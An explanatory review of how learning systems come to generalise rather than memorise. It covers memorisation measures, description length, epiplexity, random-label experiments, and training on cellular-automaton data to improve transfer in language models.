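# Data conditions under which learning systems form abstractions that generalise

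## What it means to abstract rather than memorise

A learning system is anything whose behaviour depends on earlier examples, called its training data, such as a person, an animal, a population of organisms under selection, or a computer model. Much of the research concerns neural networks, which are computer models made of many simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the network's outputs match the answers in the training data. A learning system can produce matching outputs by storing the answers, or by finding something the examples share and working out the answers from that.

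A pupil given a printed sheet of sums with their answers, each adding two numbers below 100, may learn the answers by heart, or she may learn to add the units, carry the ten and add the tens. A quiz on those sums would not reveal which she had done. IBE-UNESCO's *How does the brain learn simple arithmetic?* describes an experiment in which people repeatedly practised two made-up operations, memorising the answers to one (4 # 17 = 28, for instance) and calculating the answers to the other each time. By the end they had mastered both and answered at roughly the same speed. In brain scans, however, the memorised operation mostly activated regions associated with verbal memory, while the calculated one mostly activated regions that process numbers.

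### Memorisation, generalisation, transfer and abstraction

Memorisation means fitting the training cases one by one, so that the fit carries no information about any other case. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned the idea into a quantity for a single training case *i*:

mem(*i*) = P(correct on *i* after training with *i*) − P(correct on *i* after training without *i*)

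To test whether a pupil has memorised the line 47 + 38 = 85, we can remove it from the sheet and teach a second, identical pupil from what remains. The line scores about 0 if the second pupil still answers 85, because the rest of the sheet was enough, and about 1 if only a pupil who saw the line gets it right. Feldman suggests a threshold such as 0.5 for calling a case memorised. He also shows that the average score over the training set equals, in expectation, the generalisation gap, the amount by which accuracy on the training data exceeds accuracy on new data.

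Memorising is sometimes the right thing to do. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) gives the capital of France as a case where memorising helps. Nobody can work it out from the capitals of other countries.

Generalisation is success on cases outside the training data. In-distribution generalisation is success on new cases from the same source as the training data, such as the sums below 100 that happened to be missing from the pupil's sheet. Out-of-distribution generalisation is success on cases from a different source, such as three-digit sums or sums written out in words. The change of source is called a distribution shift. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (Lyle, 2022) gives the example of a hospital that replaces an imaging device. The patients are the same, but the images are slightly different, and a model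 that was accurate on the old images may be inaccurate on the new ones.

Transfer means learning a second task faster or better because of what was learned from a first. A pupil who understands carrying in addition should pick up column subtraction sooner than one who has only memorised the answers on a worksheet.

Abstraction is harder to pin down because it is internal to the learner. It is a representation that keeps what many cases share, drops the rest, and remains usable on new cases. The carrying procedure qualifies because it works on any pair of numbers and ignores where they are on the sheet. The learner may still retain the details that the abstraction drops. *Neural population geometry* (2021), a review of how groups of neurons encode information, notes that brain areas can represent one variable abstractly and still carry information about others. Similarly, the pupil may remember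 the colour of the ink even though her procedure doesn't use it.

Large language models, networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text, do sums using neither a list of answers nor a single rule. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, traced how Llama3-8B and three other models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =", and found neither column subtraction nor a table of answers. A small share of the units accounted for most of the arithmetic, and each responded to some crude pattern. For example, one became active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and raised the odds of the numbers in that range. Enough of these rules of thumb together single out 158. Each is a small abstraction because it holds across many sums, but the collection is far from a general method of subtraction.

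### The cost in bits

Description length makes the choice between list and rule exact. It rests on the idea that any regularity in data allows a shorter description of the data. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, states the simplest version as a two-part cost. For data *D* and a hypothesis *H*, the total is

L(*H*) + L(*D*|*H*)

where L(*H*) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and L(*D*|*H*) is the number needed to state the data once the hypothesis is known. The best hypothesis is the one with the smallest total.

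A rule is preferable to a list of answers when the rule and its corrections together take fewer bits to store. There are 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, with 199 possible answers, so a plain code uses about 7.6 bits per answer, or about 76,000 bits for the full list. Suppose a short program for column addition takes 500 bits (the true figure depends on the programming language). It reproduces every answer, so L(*D*|*H*) is zero and the total is 500 bits. Each misprint in the list would add about 13 bits to identify the line and 7.6 to record the misprinted answer. Ten misprints would bring the total to roughly 700 bits, still far below 76,000. But the answers to only twenty sums take about 150 bits to store, which is less than the program takes.

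The same sum penalises a rule that is too elaborate. A curve with enough bends will pass through any set of points exactly, but it will usually predict the next point badly. Grünwald observes that stating all its coefficients adds more to the sum than the perfect fit removes.

Applying this to neural networks is awkward because nobody knows the right way to write down a network's weights. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, point out that a two-part code needs weights rounded to some precision, and the choice affects the result. They instead use a prequential code, which doesn't encode the weights. The learner predicts each batch of answers before seeing it, and the code adds the bits needed to correct that prediction. The learner then trains on the batch. A pupil who discovers carrying halfway down the sheet needs almost no bits for the second half,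 whereas a pupil who stores answers needs the full 7.6 bits for every new line. Yang, Shi and colleagues subtract the bits needed to encode the same answers using the fully trained model. On two standard collections of small images, the difference had correlations above 0.9 with the generalisation gap. Two image collections are a narrow base, but the measure has the practical advantage of needing no test data.

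Counting bits also helps separate memorised from general knowledge within one model. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) note that a model can output the correct value of 2 to the power of 100 without having seen it before. They therefore count as memorised only the bits a trained model saves when encoding a text beyond those a reference model would save, where the reference model stands in for general knowledge of the source. For real text, the reference is a larger language model, so the accuracy of the split depends on how good that model is.

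Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, trained models on an artificial language whose grammar they wrote themselves. A model that has learned nothing needs 35.4 bits to encode a six-word sentence, and one that has learned the grammar perfectly needs 20.9. A model that needs fewer than 20.9 bits must have stored something about that particular sentence. Early in training, the number of bits needed for familiar and unseen sentences fell together towards 20.9. Later, the larger models went below 20.9 on familiar sentences and got worse on unseen ones, while the smallest stayed close to 20.9. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence against Morris and colleagues, who report that models memorise until their capacity is full and only then generalise. The two findings may conflict less than they appear to,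 because Morris and colleagues drew their conclusion mainly from models trained on datasets of different sizes, whereas Wang and colleagues followed single models through training.

### Learning in the weights and learning in the context

In-weights learning stores information in a network's weights through training. Some networks are also capable of in-context learning, which solves a new task from examples in the input without changing the weights, much as a person can solve an exam question by following the worked examples above it. In-context learning still depends on the weights, as *Breaking through the learning plateaus of in-context learning in Transformer* (2023) notes, because the network must already have acquired the ability to use examples.

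Experimenters distinguish abstraction from memorisation with tests that rule out one of them. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) uses a small transformer, the network design behind current language models, and a vocabulary of 16 common and 64 rare symbols. The network is given four pairs of symbols and must complete a fifth. In one test, every symbol is rare, so the network has to copy the answer from the pairs in the input. In the other, every symbol is common and the right pair is missing from the input, so the answer can only come from the network's weights.

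Neither storing information in a network's weights nor supplying it in context guarantees abstraction. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) reports that transformers tend to apply rules when they generalise from information in their weights, and to rely on resemblance to single examples when they generalise from information in context. The paper suggests that training on natural language can reverse the second tendency, which would mean that it depends on the data as much as on the network.

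### What the tests can and cannot show

The most common test is to train a learner on some cases and count its errors on the rest, which are held out. A pupil who has only memorised a sheet of sums will fail this test because she cannot answer a sum that is not on the sheet. But a low error rate is weaker evidence of abstraction than people tend to assume. A pupil who remembers that 47 + 38 = 85 can guess that 47 + 39 is close to 85, so she can do well without a rule if the test accepts approximate answers. *Unifying Principles of Generalization* (Wu, Meder and Schulz, 2024) reviews a long dispute over whether people generalise by rules or by similarity to remembered cases, and reports that models combining the two have largely prevailed. The held-out cases must also be new to the learner. Ilievski and colleagues cite a finding that ChatGPT did surprisingly well on tests published before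 its release and much worse on later ones, a sign that test material had leaked into its training data.

A test on a shifted source is harder to pass by matching questions to memorised examples, because nothing on a sheet of two-digit sums resembles 4,718 + 2,306 closely enough to help. But a good result covers only the shift that the experimenter thought of. Lyle notes that cross-validation, which holds back different parts of the data in turn, cannot reveal a weakness to changes that nobody built into the evaluation. A bad result is also ambiguous, since a pupil who stumbles over "four thousand seven hundred and eighteen" may add well but read slowly.

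Researchers measure transfer by comparing a practised learner with a fresh one on a second task. *Arithmetic learning in advanced age* reports that younger adults transferred practice on multiplication to related divisions better than older adults did. But someone who has memorised 7 × 13 = 91 can answer 91 ÷ 7 by reversing that fact, so transfer between such closely related problems may show only memorisation. Slow learning of the second task can also mislead. Lyle found that networks trained by reward can lose their ability to fit new targets as training goes on, and such a network would learn slowly even if its first task had taught it something useful.

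A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a network's internal activity or from recordings of neurons. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the system uses it. Nikankin and colleagues therefore combined probes with interventions, in which they replaced one component's activity with its activity on a different sum and checked whether the answer changed.

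A stricter test is to train a probe in one condition and test it in another. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, imagine a network that sees red and blue squares and circles. The network's activity for each kind of picture is a point in a space, so there is a direction from circle to square for each colour. They score abstraction as α, the cosine of the angle between the red and blue directions. If α is 1, the direction is the same for both colours. A probe that learned shape from red pictures misclassifies blue ones at a rate of about Φ(−α*d*/2σ), where *d* is the distance between the average activity for blue squares and for blue circles, σ is the spread of activity for blue pictures along the probe's direction, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *d* equal to 4σ, the error is about 2% at α = 1, 16% at α = 0.5, and 50% (chance) at α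 = 0.

The stricter test can also give a clear negative result. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (2026) used the cross-condition test because the geometry of its recordings looked as if it could support abstraction but was not enough to show it. The decoder for gaze position did not carry over to the prey that the person had not chosen, though the data did support shared codes for several other pairings. A passed test is likewise evidence only about the variable and conditions tested.

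### The learner's share

Given the same sheet of sums, one pupil can memorise the answers while another learns the rule, and networks differ in the same way. No data condition favours abstraction for every possible learner. Ilievski and colleagues cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which holds that, assuming no prior knowledge, all learners generalise equally well on average across every possible source of data. A learner generalises better than this average only because its built-in preferences suit its data.

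Yang, Saxe and Latham can say exactly what the data contribute in their simplest network. Let ν be the strength of the specific pairing of shape with colour relative to the strength of shape alone, measured once in the inputs (ν_x) and once in the target answers (ν_y). Training then ends at

α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

If both ratios are 0.25, α ends at 0.6; if either is zero, abstraction is perfect. Deeper networks reach higher values of α, and the size of the initial weights limits how high α rises during training. In networks of ReLUs, a common type of unit that outputs zero for any negative input, the targets matter less and the inputs matter more.

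The amount of training also matters. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses how in-context learning appears under certain properties of the data and can then fade with further training on the same data. Some effects hold across architectures. *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (2024) finds that networks much simpler than transformers also move from in-weights to in-context solutions as the number of training tasks grows. Even so, findings about data always depend on the learner and how it was trained.

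### Static data and random data

At one extreme, no new data ever arrives. If every quiz comes from the same sheet of sums, a pupil can answer everything from a memorised list, and learning a procedure for unseen sums would take extra effort for no benefit. Grünwald gives the example of a string of 10,000 binary digits that repeats 0001. A one-line program can print it, but that short program contains only one stored case and an instruction to repeat it.

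At the other extreme, fully random data give a learner nothing to abstract. If the answers on the sheet were filled in by rolling dice, no line would help predict any other. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) states that when the rest of the data do not predict a label, a learner can fit it only by memorising it. Experiments with randomly labelled images have shown that networks can do this. Morris and colleagues used random strings to measure how much a network can hold, and found about 3.6 bits per weight for GPT-type models. At that rate, a network with a million weights could store some 470,000 dice-rolled answers and still predict the next one no better than chance. Grünwald notes that the shortest program for producing a string of 10,000 coin tosses almost certainly just contains the string.

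Both extremes therefore have little epiplexity, which is the amount of structure, in bits, that a learner with a given amount of computation can extract from data. Data can be partly predictable and still have little of it. Grünwald's third string has about four times as many 0s as 1s, so it can be compressed from 10,000 bits to roughly 7,200, but its only regularity is that proportion, and the rest is noise. In a sheet of correct sums, by contrast, hardly any two lines are alike, but one short procedure produces all the answers.

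## Structure that a limited learner can find

Most data lie somewhere between random answers and answers that follow a rule exactly. A learner's training score isn't enough to tell where, because a large network can get every training case right even when there is no rule to find.

### Random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained the same network, with the same settings, on two versions of CIFAR10, a collection of 50,000 training photographs in ten categories such as cats and trucks. One version had the true labels and the other had random ones. The network, which had about 1.65 million weights, learned every label in both versions, and the random labels took only slightly longer. On new photographs, it was right 85.75% of the time after training on the true labels and 9.78% of the time after training on the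 random ones, which is no better than guessing. A simpler network showed the same pattern, with 52.39% and 10.48%. On ImageNet, which has about a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels with settings that had not been adjusted for the task.

This was a problem for the usual explanation of generalisation, that a model does well on new cases because it isn't flexible enough to fit just anything. Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of flexibility, is the degree to which a type of model can fit random labels. These networks score close to the maximum, so the measure puts no useful limit on their errors. Ten years later, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats it as a puzzle that networks able to represent so many functions generalise well. But the network was the same in both of Zhang's conditions, so the gap between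 85.75% and 9.78% has to come from the data.

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) showed in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* that networks also learn real images and noise differently. They trained 100 networks for a single pass through the data, each from different starting weights. After that pass, almost all the networks classified certain real images correctly and certain others incorrectly, probably because the easy images fit a pattern that many images share. With noise, the differences between cases were about what chance would produce. Similarly, a pupil learning addition will probably master the sums without carrying first, but no line is easier than another on a sheet filled in by rolling dice.

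Adding training cases slowed learning on both real images and noise, but much more on noise. A new real image mostly repeats patterns found in the others, whereas the network has to store each noise image separately.

Arpit and colleagues also trained networks on image sets in which between 20% and 80% of the labels were random. Accuracy on new images peaked before the networks had fitted the training set, then fell as they memorised the random labels. So the networks learned the shared patterns before the exceptions. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, made random labels harder to memorise but did not reduce accuracy on real data.

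A dataset with random labels still has structure in its images. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks that trained on randomly labelled CIFAR10 images and then on fresh ones. The first stage helped the second in some conditions and hurt it in others, so the networks must have learned something about the images. Checking whether the labels are random is therefore not enough to measure the structure in a dataset.

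### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

The best-known measures of information give their highest scores to noise. Shannon entropy measures how unpredictable data are, and Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints them. Coin tosses score highest on both. Neither measure takes account of how much computation a learner can afford, which Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, consider essential. They start from the two-part cost that section 1 applied to the sheet of sums and add a time limit *T*:

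P* = the program P that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)], among programs that run within time *T*

Here X is the dataset, treated as a random draw from its source. Each candidate program P assigns a probability P(X) to every dataset that the source might produce. |P| is the length of the program in bits, log₂ 1/P(X) is the number of bits needed to encode the data with its help, and E is the average over possible datasets. The two parts of the winning total then get separate names:

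epiplexity S_T(X) = |P*|

time-bounded entropy H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

Section 1's sheet of 10,000 sums with ten random misprints had a total cost of about 700 bits. The 500-bit addition program is the sheet's epiplexity, and the 200 or so bits that correct the misprints are its time-bounded entropy. (Strictly, these are the conditional versions, in which the learner has the questions and must only predict the answers.)

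For a string of *n* coin tosses, a very short program can give every possible string the same probability, and encoding the string then takes *n* bits. A longer program cannot shorten the encoding on average, so the short program is the best choice. The epiplexity is therefore a small constant, and the time-bounded entropy is about *n*.

A source that prints either 010101… or 101010…, with equal probability, also needs only a short program, plus one further bit to specify which string it printed.

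Pseudorandom data are more surprising. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. ("Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.) Suppose the generator turns a 128-bit seed into a million bits. The Shannon entropy is only 128 bits, because the seed determines everything else. A learner with unlimited time could try all 2¹²⁸ seeds, find the one that matches the beginning of the string and predict the rest perfectly. A fast learner can't do this, and if it found any other way to predict the digits noticeably better than chance, it would have distinguished the string from coin tosses. Its best model is therefore the short program for coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for a generator with *k* seed bits and *n* output bits,

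n − 2 − nε(k) < H_poly ≤ n + c

S_poly ≤ c + nε(k)

where ε(*k*) is the largest advantage that any fast program has in distinguishing the output from coin tosses, *c* is a constant, and "poly" means that the learner is fast in the sense above. For a good generator, *n*ε(*k*) is negligible. The string has almost a million bits of time-bounded entropy and hardly any epiplexity, even though a short program produced it. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but modern cryptography depends on them.

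Proving that anything has high epiplexity is harder. Under a similar assumption, Finzi and colleagues show that some sources have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, but a logarithm grows very slowly. The claim that text or chess games contain a great deal of structure is based on measurements, not on a proof.

### Reading structure from a loss curve

Since nobody can search through all possible programs, the measurements consider only neural networks. A network's weights may take up far more space than what it has learned, especially if it is large and has seen little data. The simpler estimate therefore uses the prequential code from section 1, in which the network predicts each piece of data before training on it. The pieces are called tokens, and the loss is the number of bits needed to encode the next one. The estimate is

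|P*| ≈ Σᵢ [log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(Zᵢ)]

where Zᵢ is the token at step *i*, Pᵢ is the network just before it trains on that token, and P_M is the network at the end. Each term is the number of extra bits the token cost because the network had not finished learning. On a plot of loss against tokens, the sum is the area under the curve and above the final loss.

Suppose that three sources each supply a million tokens, and that an untrained network needs 1 bit per token for all of them.

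| Source | Loss during training | Estimated epiplexity | Bits left unpredictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | Stays at 1 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Repeating pattern | Falls steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 1,000 tokens | ½ × 1,000 × 1 = 500 | 0 |
| Structured source | Falls steadily from 1.0 to 0.6 over the whole run | ½ × 1,000,000 × 0.4 = 200,000 | 600,000 |

The structured source has 400 times the epiplexity of the repeating pattern, although its final loss is higher. Final loss measures only what the network still can't predict, so a network can reach the same loss on two datasets after learning very different amounts from them.

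The estimate also shows how structure grows with the amount of data. In many large training runs, the part of the loss that more data can remove shrinks as (*D*/*D*₀)^(−β), where *D* is the number of tokens so far and *D*₀ and β are constants for the dataset. If computation is plentiful, the area above the final loss after *N* tokens is

S = β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × N^(1−β)

With β = 0.3, for example, doubling the dataset multiplies its epiplexity by 2^0.7, or about 1.6, so the larger dataset has more structure to find in total but less per token.

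Finzi and colleagues call this estimate heuristic. It subtracts one code length from another, and each is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest possible code, so the difference could be above or below the true value. The argument behind the estimate also shows only that some short program could reproduce the trained network, and that program might take longer than *T* to run.

The stricter method uses two networks. A teacher trains on the real data, and a student trains on tokens sampled from the teacher. Any sample from the teacher will do, so the code doesn't need extra bits to specify the randomness in a particular one. Each step needs a number of bits roughly equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student, a measure of how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's. The total over all steps is the length of an actual program that rebuilds the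 student in a known time. The method typically takes 2 to 10 times as long as ordinary training. The loss-curve estimate is usually several times larger, but the two methods rank datasets similarly, particularly when the datasets are of the same kind.

### Three rules of equal length

Elementary cellular automata show that the length of a generating rule is a poor guide to the structure of its output. Each automaton is a row of cells that are either 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so 8 bits can specify any of them.

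Finzi and colleagues filled rows of 64 cells at random, applied a rule for 48 steps and trained language-model networks to predict the final row from the first. They compared rules 15, 30 and 54. Rule 15 sets each cell to the opposite of its left-hand neighbour. Over 48 steps the reversals cancel out, and the row simply shifts by 48 cells. The networks learned this quickly, and both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low. With rule 30 the loss hardly moved, so the output was effectively random for these learners, with high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel and collide. Its loss kept falling slowly, giving high epiplexity and moderate time-bounded entropy.

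Rule 30 is also deterministic, so the final row follows entirely from the first row and the rule. Its output looked random because of the computation needed to work it out.

### Chess games in two orders

For a learner with unlimited computation, the order in which it predicts two things makes no difference to the total information:

H(X) + H(Y|X) = H(Y) + H(X|Y)

A task can be much harder for a limited learner in one direction than in the other. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, for example, but recovering them from their product is not. Finzi and colleagues ran the cellular automaton rule 30 for eight steps and trained networks to predict the final state from the initial one, and the reverse. The networks reached the lowest theoretically possible loss when predicting forwards, but stayed above it when predicting backwards.

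The same group then wrote out a large collection of online chess games in two ways, one with the moves followed by the final position and the other with the final position first. A network can find the final position by following the moves, but when the position comes first, it has to infer how the game might have reached it. Putting the position first raised both the time-bounded entropy and the epiplexity, meaning that the networks predicted these games less well but had more to learn from them. At small computing budgets the difference disappeared, probably because the networks learned only surface statistics that the two versions share.

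Finzi and colleagues tested whether the extra structure was useful by training the networks further on two new tasks. The two kinds of network did equally well at finding the best move in a chess puzzle, but the position-first network was considerably better at judging which side was ahead and by how much. The researchers think it had developed a richer representation of the board.

That may be true, but the two versions differ in more than the amount of structure. Both later tasks start from a position and require an answer that depends on it, which the position-first network had already practised. In the moves-first version, the position comes last, so the network never has to predict anything from it. The position-first network's advantage could therefore come from practising the same kind of problem as the later tasks.

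### Text, chess and images

By the stricter estimate, web text had the most epiplexity of three natural sources, followed by chess games and then a collection of small images. The comparison used a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations and networks of up to 160 million weights. The images had the most information in total, but over 99% of it was unpredictable detail such as exact pixel values. Even in text, epiplexity was a tiny share of the total information.

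Finzi and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why training on text improves performance on many other tasks, whereas training on images does not. Three sources can't establish that, since text and images differ in many other ways. For instance, the tasks used to judge transfer often involve language.

Measured epiplexity also depends on how the data are encoded. In a separate set of loss-curve estimates for much larger datasets, encoding images as sequences of learned visual codes raised epiplexity substantially. This encoding probably lets a network learn less about fine detail and more about what the image contains.

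### When exact calculation is out of reach

A pupil with a computer can find the last digit of 7¹⁰⁰ by multiplying, but a pupil without one has to notice that the last digits of the powers of 7 repeat in the order 7, 9, 3, 1, so the hundredth is 1. The second pupil therefore learns more about the powers of 7, despite having less computing power.

Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid, has a short rule but produces recognisable objects, including blocks that stay still and "gliders" that move diagonally. A learner with enough time can predict a distant future state by applying the rule repeatedly. A learner without that time can still make good predictions if it knows the kinds of object, how fast they move and what happens when they collide. This knowledge takes more bits to write down than the rule does, so the same data have higher epiplexity for the learner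 with less time.

Finzi and colleagues use this difference to define emergence. Two learners with different time limits find about the same amount of structure in a single step of the system. Over many steps, the learner with less time has to find more structure than the other, and the gap grows without limit as the system gets larger. They haven't proved that the Game of Life meets this definition, but they tested the idea on rule 54. Some networks predicted the final row directly, while others worked through the intermediate rows. At small compute budgets, the direct networks gave the shorter total description, and their epiplexity rose with more compute. Beyond a certain budget, the step-by-step networks suddenly gave the shorter description and epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because these networks had learned the short rule and now had enough compute to run it.

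Similarly, a short program could in principle play perfect chess by searching every line of play to the end, but no real computer could finish the search. AlphaZero, a system that learned chess by playing against itself, used a network with millions of weights to play very well with a feasible amount of computation.

Extra computation lets a learner with little of it find patterns that it would otherwise miss, as in the chess games. More computation reduces the structure a learner finds only if a short exact method exists and the learner has enough computation to use it. For natural data, that method might be simulating the underlying physics, which would take far more computation than any learner will have in the foreseeable future. Finzi and colleagues therefore expect epiplexity in natural data to keep rising with computation.

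Hiding information from a learner can also force it to find structure. In another of their experiments, each sequence used eight distinct symbols, and the current symbol determined the odds of the next. The network received a table of these odds with some entries missing, followed by a sequence of 512 symbols. It could look up the odds that were in the table, but had to estimate the missing ones from the sequence so far. Epiplexity was higher when the table was partly complete, so that the network had to do both, than when it was complete or empty. The program that generated the data had the complete table and never estimated any odds, so the network had learned a procedure that the program didn't use.

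### More structure and better transfer

The main reason to want data with high epiplexity is that a learner might reuse what it has found on other tasks. Finzi and colleagues caution that all of the structure a learner extracts may be irrelevant to a particular later task. Their evidence for reuse comes mainly from the chess experiment, a few comparisons of training data, and earlier work in which rules like rule 54 were the most useful preparation for other tasks.

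*Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Su, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2026) tests the link between epiplexity and transfer, which it calls "largely untested". Qiu and Wilson worked on both this paper and the original one, so the test is not independent. The team trained a separate network of 124 million weights on each of five text collections, including Wikipedia, computer code and biomedical papers, and measured average accuracy on seven tasks. Accuracy was higher for collections with higher epiplexity, with a correlation of 0.88, whereas its correlation with the size of the trained weights was only 0.01. The epiplexity correlation rests on only five data points, and its p-value of 0.05 is borderline. Choosing training text by its predicted epiplexity also helped, but only by about one percentage point over sampling without selection.

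The same researchers tried using epiplexity as a target for artificial text. One copy of GPT-2, an early language model, generated text for another copy to train on, and a reward shaped what it generated. When the reward was for predictable text, about 47% of the generator's four-token sequences were repeats, compared with 3% in real text. When the reward depended only on what the learner gained from the latest batch, the output drifted towards noise. A reward based on epiplexity, which measured the learner's improvement on everything generated so far, avoided both problems. But the learner did only slightly better on later tasks, scoring 76.7 on average, against 76.0 for one trained on text from an unmodified generator. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the differences between the generators were small compared with the variation between repeated runs.

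*A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (Li, 2026) challenges the idea that the total amount of structure in a dataset can predict transfer. A thick book of chess games contains more structure than a page of sums, but the page is better preparation for an arithmetic test. Li built two artificial datasets with this kind of mismatch. Every sequence had a long background section and a short ending, and in some sequences the ending followed a rule about whether two symbols belonged to the same group. Dataset A had an elaborate, highly regular background, but the rule applied in only 10% of its sequences. Dataset B had a simpler background, and the rule applied in 95%. Li trained a small transformer on each dataset, then used a probe to measure how well the network's internal activity supported the grouping task when the background changed.

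Li's measure of structure ranked A above B in all three runs. But accuracy on the grouping task was higher with B by 25 percentage points in one run and 47 in another, and slightly lower in the third. Li then made the rule equally common in the two datasets but kept the difference in background. The structure scores stayed as far apart as before, while the average difference in accuracy shrank to less than one point. The elaborate background had raised A's structure score without improving accuracy on the task.

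The experiment tests epiplexity only indirectly, because Li's score is essentially the lowest loss the network reached on held-out data, with lower loss counting as more structure. An endlessly repeating pattern would therefore score extremely well, although its epiplexity is close to zero. Li might have found a different ranking by using the area under the loss curve. The objection to using a total would still apply, because any measure that ignores the later task also counts structure the task doesn't need.

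## Training on rule-generated data without meaning

A network trained on text or chess games may carry over facts about language or chess as well as general ways of finding structure. Researchers can remove the facts by training on meaningless data, such as rows of cells that follow a rule or strings of matching brackets. If the network then learns an unrelated task better than a network without this training, the structure alone must have helped.

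### How a cellular automaton works

In the elementary cellular automata of section 2, the number of a rule is also its definition. In binary, 110 is 01101110, and those eight digits are the new values for the eight possible neighbourhoods:

| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

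The row 0 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 wraps around, so its two ends are neighbours. The third cell is a 1 with a 0 on its left and a 1 on its right, so its neighbourhood is 011 and it stays 1. The fifth cell is a 0 between two 1s (101), so it becomes 1. Updating all eight cells at once gives 0 1 1 1 1 1 0 0. A second update gives 1 1 0 0 0 1 0 0, where the three cells in the middle of the block of 1s have become 0 because their neighbourhood was 111.

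In the 1980s, Stephen Wolfram sorted the rules for these systems into four classes by what they do to a random starting row. Class I rules soon make all the cells the same. Class II rules settle into simple repeating patterns. Class III rules, such as rule 30, stay chaotic. Class IV rules produce complicated structures that persist and interact. One of these, rule 110, can carry out any computation if given the right starting row.

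### One network for each rule

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, trained a separate copy of GPT-2 on each of many elementary cellular automaton rules. Each training sequence was a window of 60 successive rows, 100 cells wide, and the network had to predict either the next row or the row five steps ahead. They then froze the network and trained only new input and output layers for each later task, so the frozen layers could contribute only what they had learned from the automaton.

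Two of the later tasks were puzzles on a grid. In the easy one, squares changed colour in a fixed order, and the network had to continue the sequence. In the hard one, shapes changed colour, rotated and moved at the same time. Most networks eventually got nearly everything right, so the score was 1 divided by the number of passes through the data needed to reach 80% accuracy. The third task was to predict moves in chess games between strong players, and the score was the final accuracy.

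Networks generally did better when trained on automata with higher Lempel-Ziv complexity, which counts the distinct substrings in a sequence. The correlation between this complexity and the score was 0.73 for the easy puzzles, 0.39 for the hard ones and 0.44 for chess.

The order of the rows mattered too. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the rows but left each one intact, the networks took much longer to learn the easy puzzles, and some never reached 80%. So the patterns within single rows can't account for the benefit.

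What the networks had learned is less clear. The next row depends only on the current one, so a network could predict it perfectly with the eight-digit rule and no memory. But the networks trained on more complex rules gave more attention to the previous ten rows, and the researchers conjecture that using this history helped them later. The attention scores don't confirm the conjecture, because a network can attend to a row that makes little difference to its prediction. The researchers had also expected that predicting five steps ahead would force a richer solution, but it led to worse results than predicting one.

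### From automata to text

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, tested whether automata could also help a network learn language. Language models get most of their ability from pretraining, a long first stage of next-token prediction on text. The researchers added a short stage before it, called pre-pretraining.

Their automata run on a 12 × 12 grid whose cells each have one of ten states. The rule is a small, untrained neural network with random weights, which computes each cell's next state from the 3 × 3 block around it. Each sequence uses a new network. To make tokens, the researchers cut each grid into 2 × 2 patches. Each of the 10,000 possible patches is one token in the vocabulary, and a sequence lists the patches of a few dozen successive grids.

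Many random rules produce repetitive sequences, so the researchers compressed each sequence with gzip, a common file-compression program, and kept only those that stayed above 50% of their original size.

The language models trained first on 164 million of these tokens, then on ordinary data. The second stage started with the weights from the first, except those in the layers that translate tokens into and out of the network, and every weight could change. The table gives the final perplexity of models with 1.6 billion weights. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 14 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens.

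| Data in the added stage | Web text | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added stage | 14.66 | 8.11 | 1.92 |
| Neural cellular automata | 13.82 | 7.70 | 1.84 |
| Nested brackets | 14.36 | 7.91 | 1.85 |
| Web text from another collection | 14.69 | 8.14 | 1.89 |

The automata lowered perplexity by 4% to 6%. The models also reached the final perplexity of an ordinary model up to 1.6 times as fast, counting the automaton tokens. (The headline figure is "up to 6%", but a smaller model with 400 million weights improved by 8.6% on web text.)

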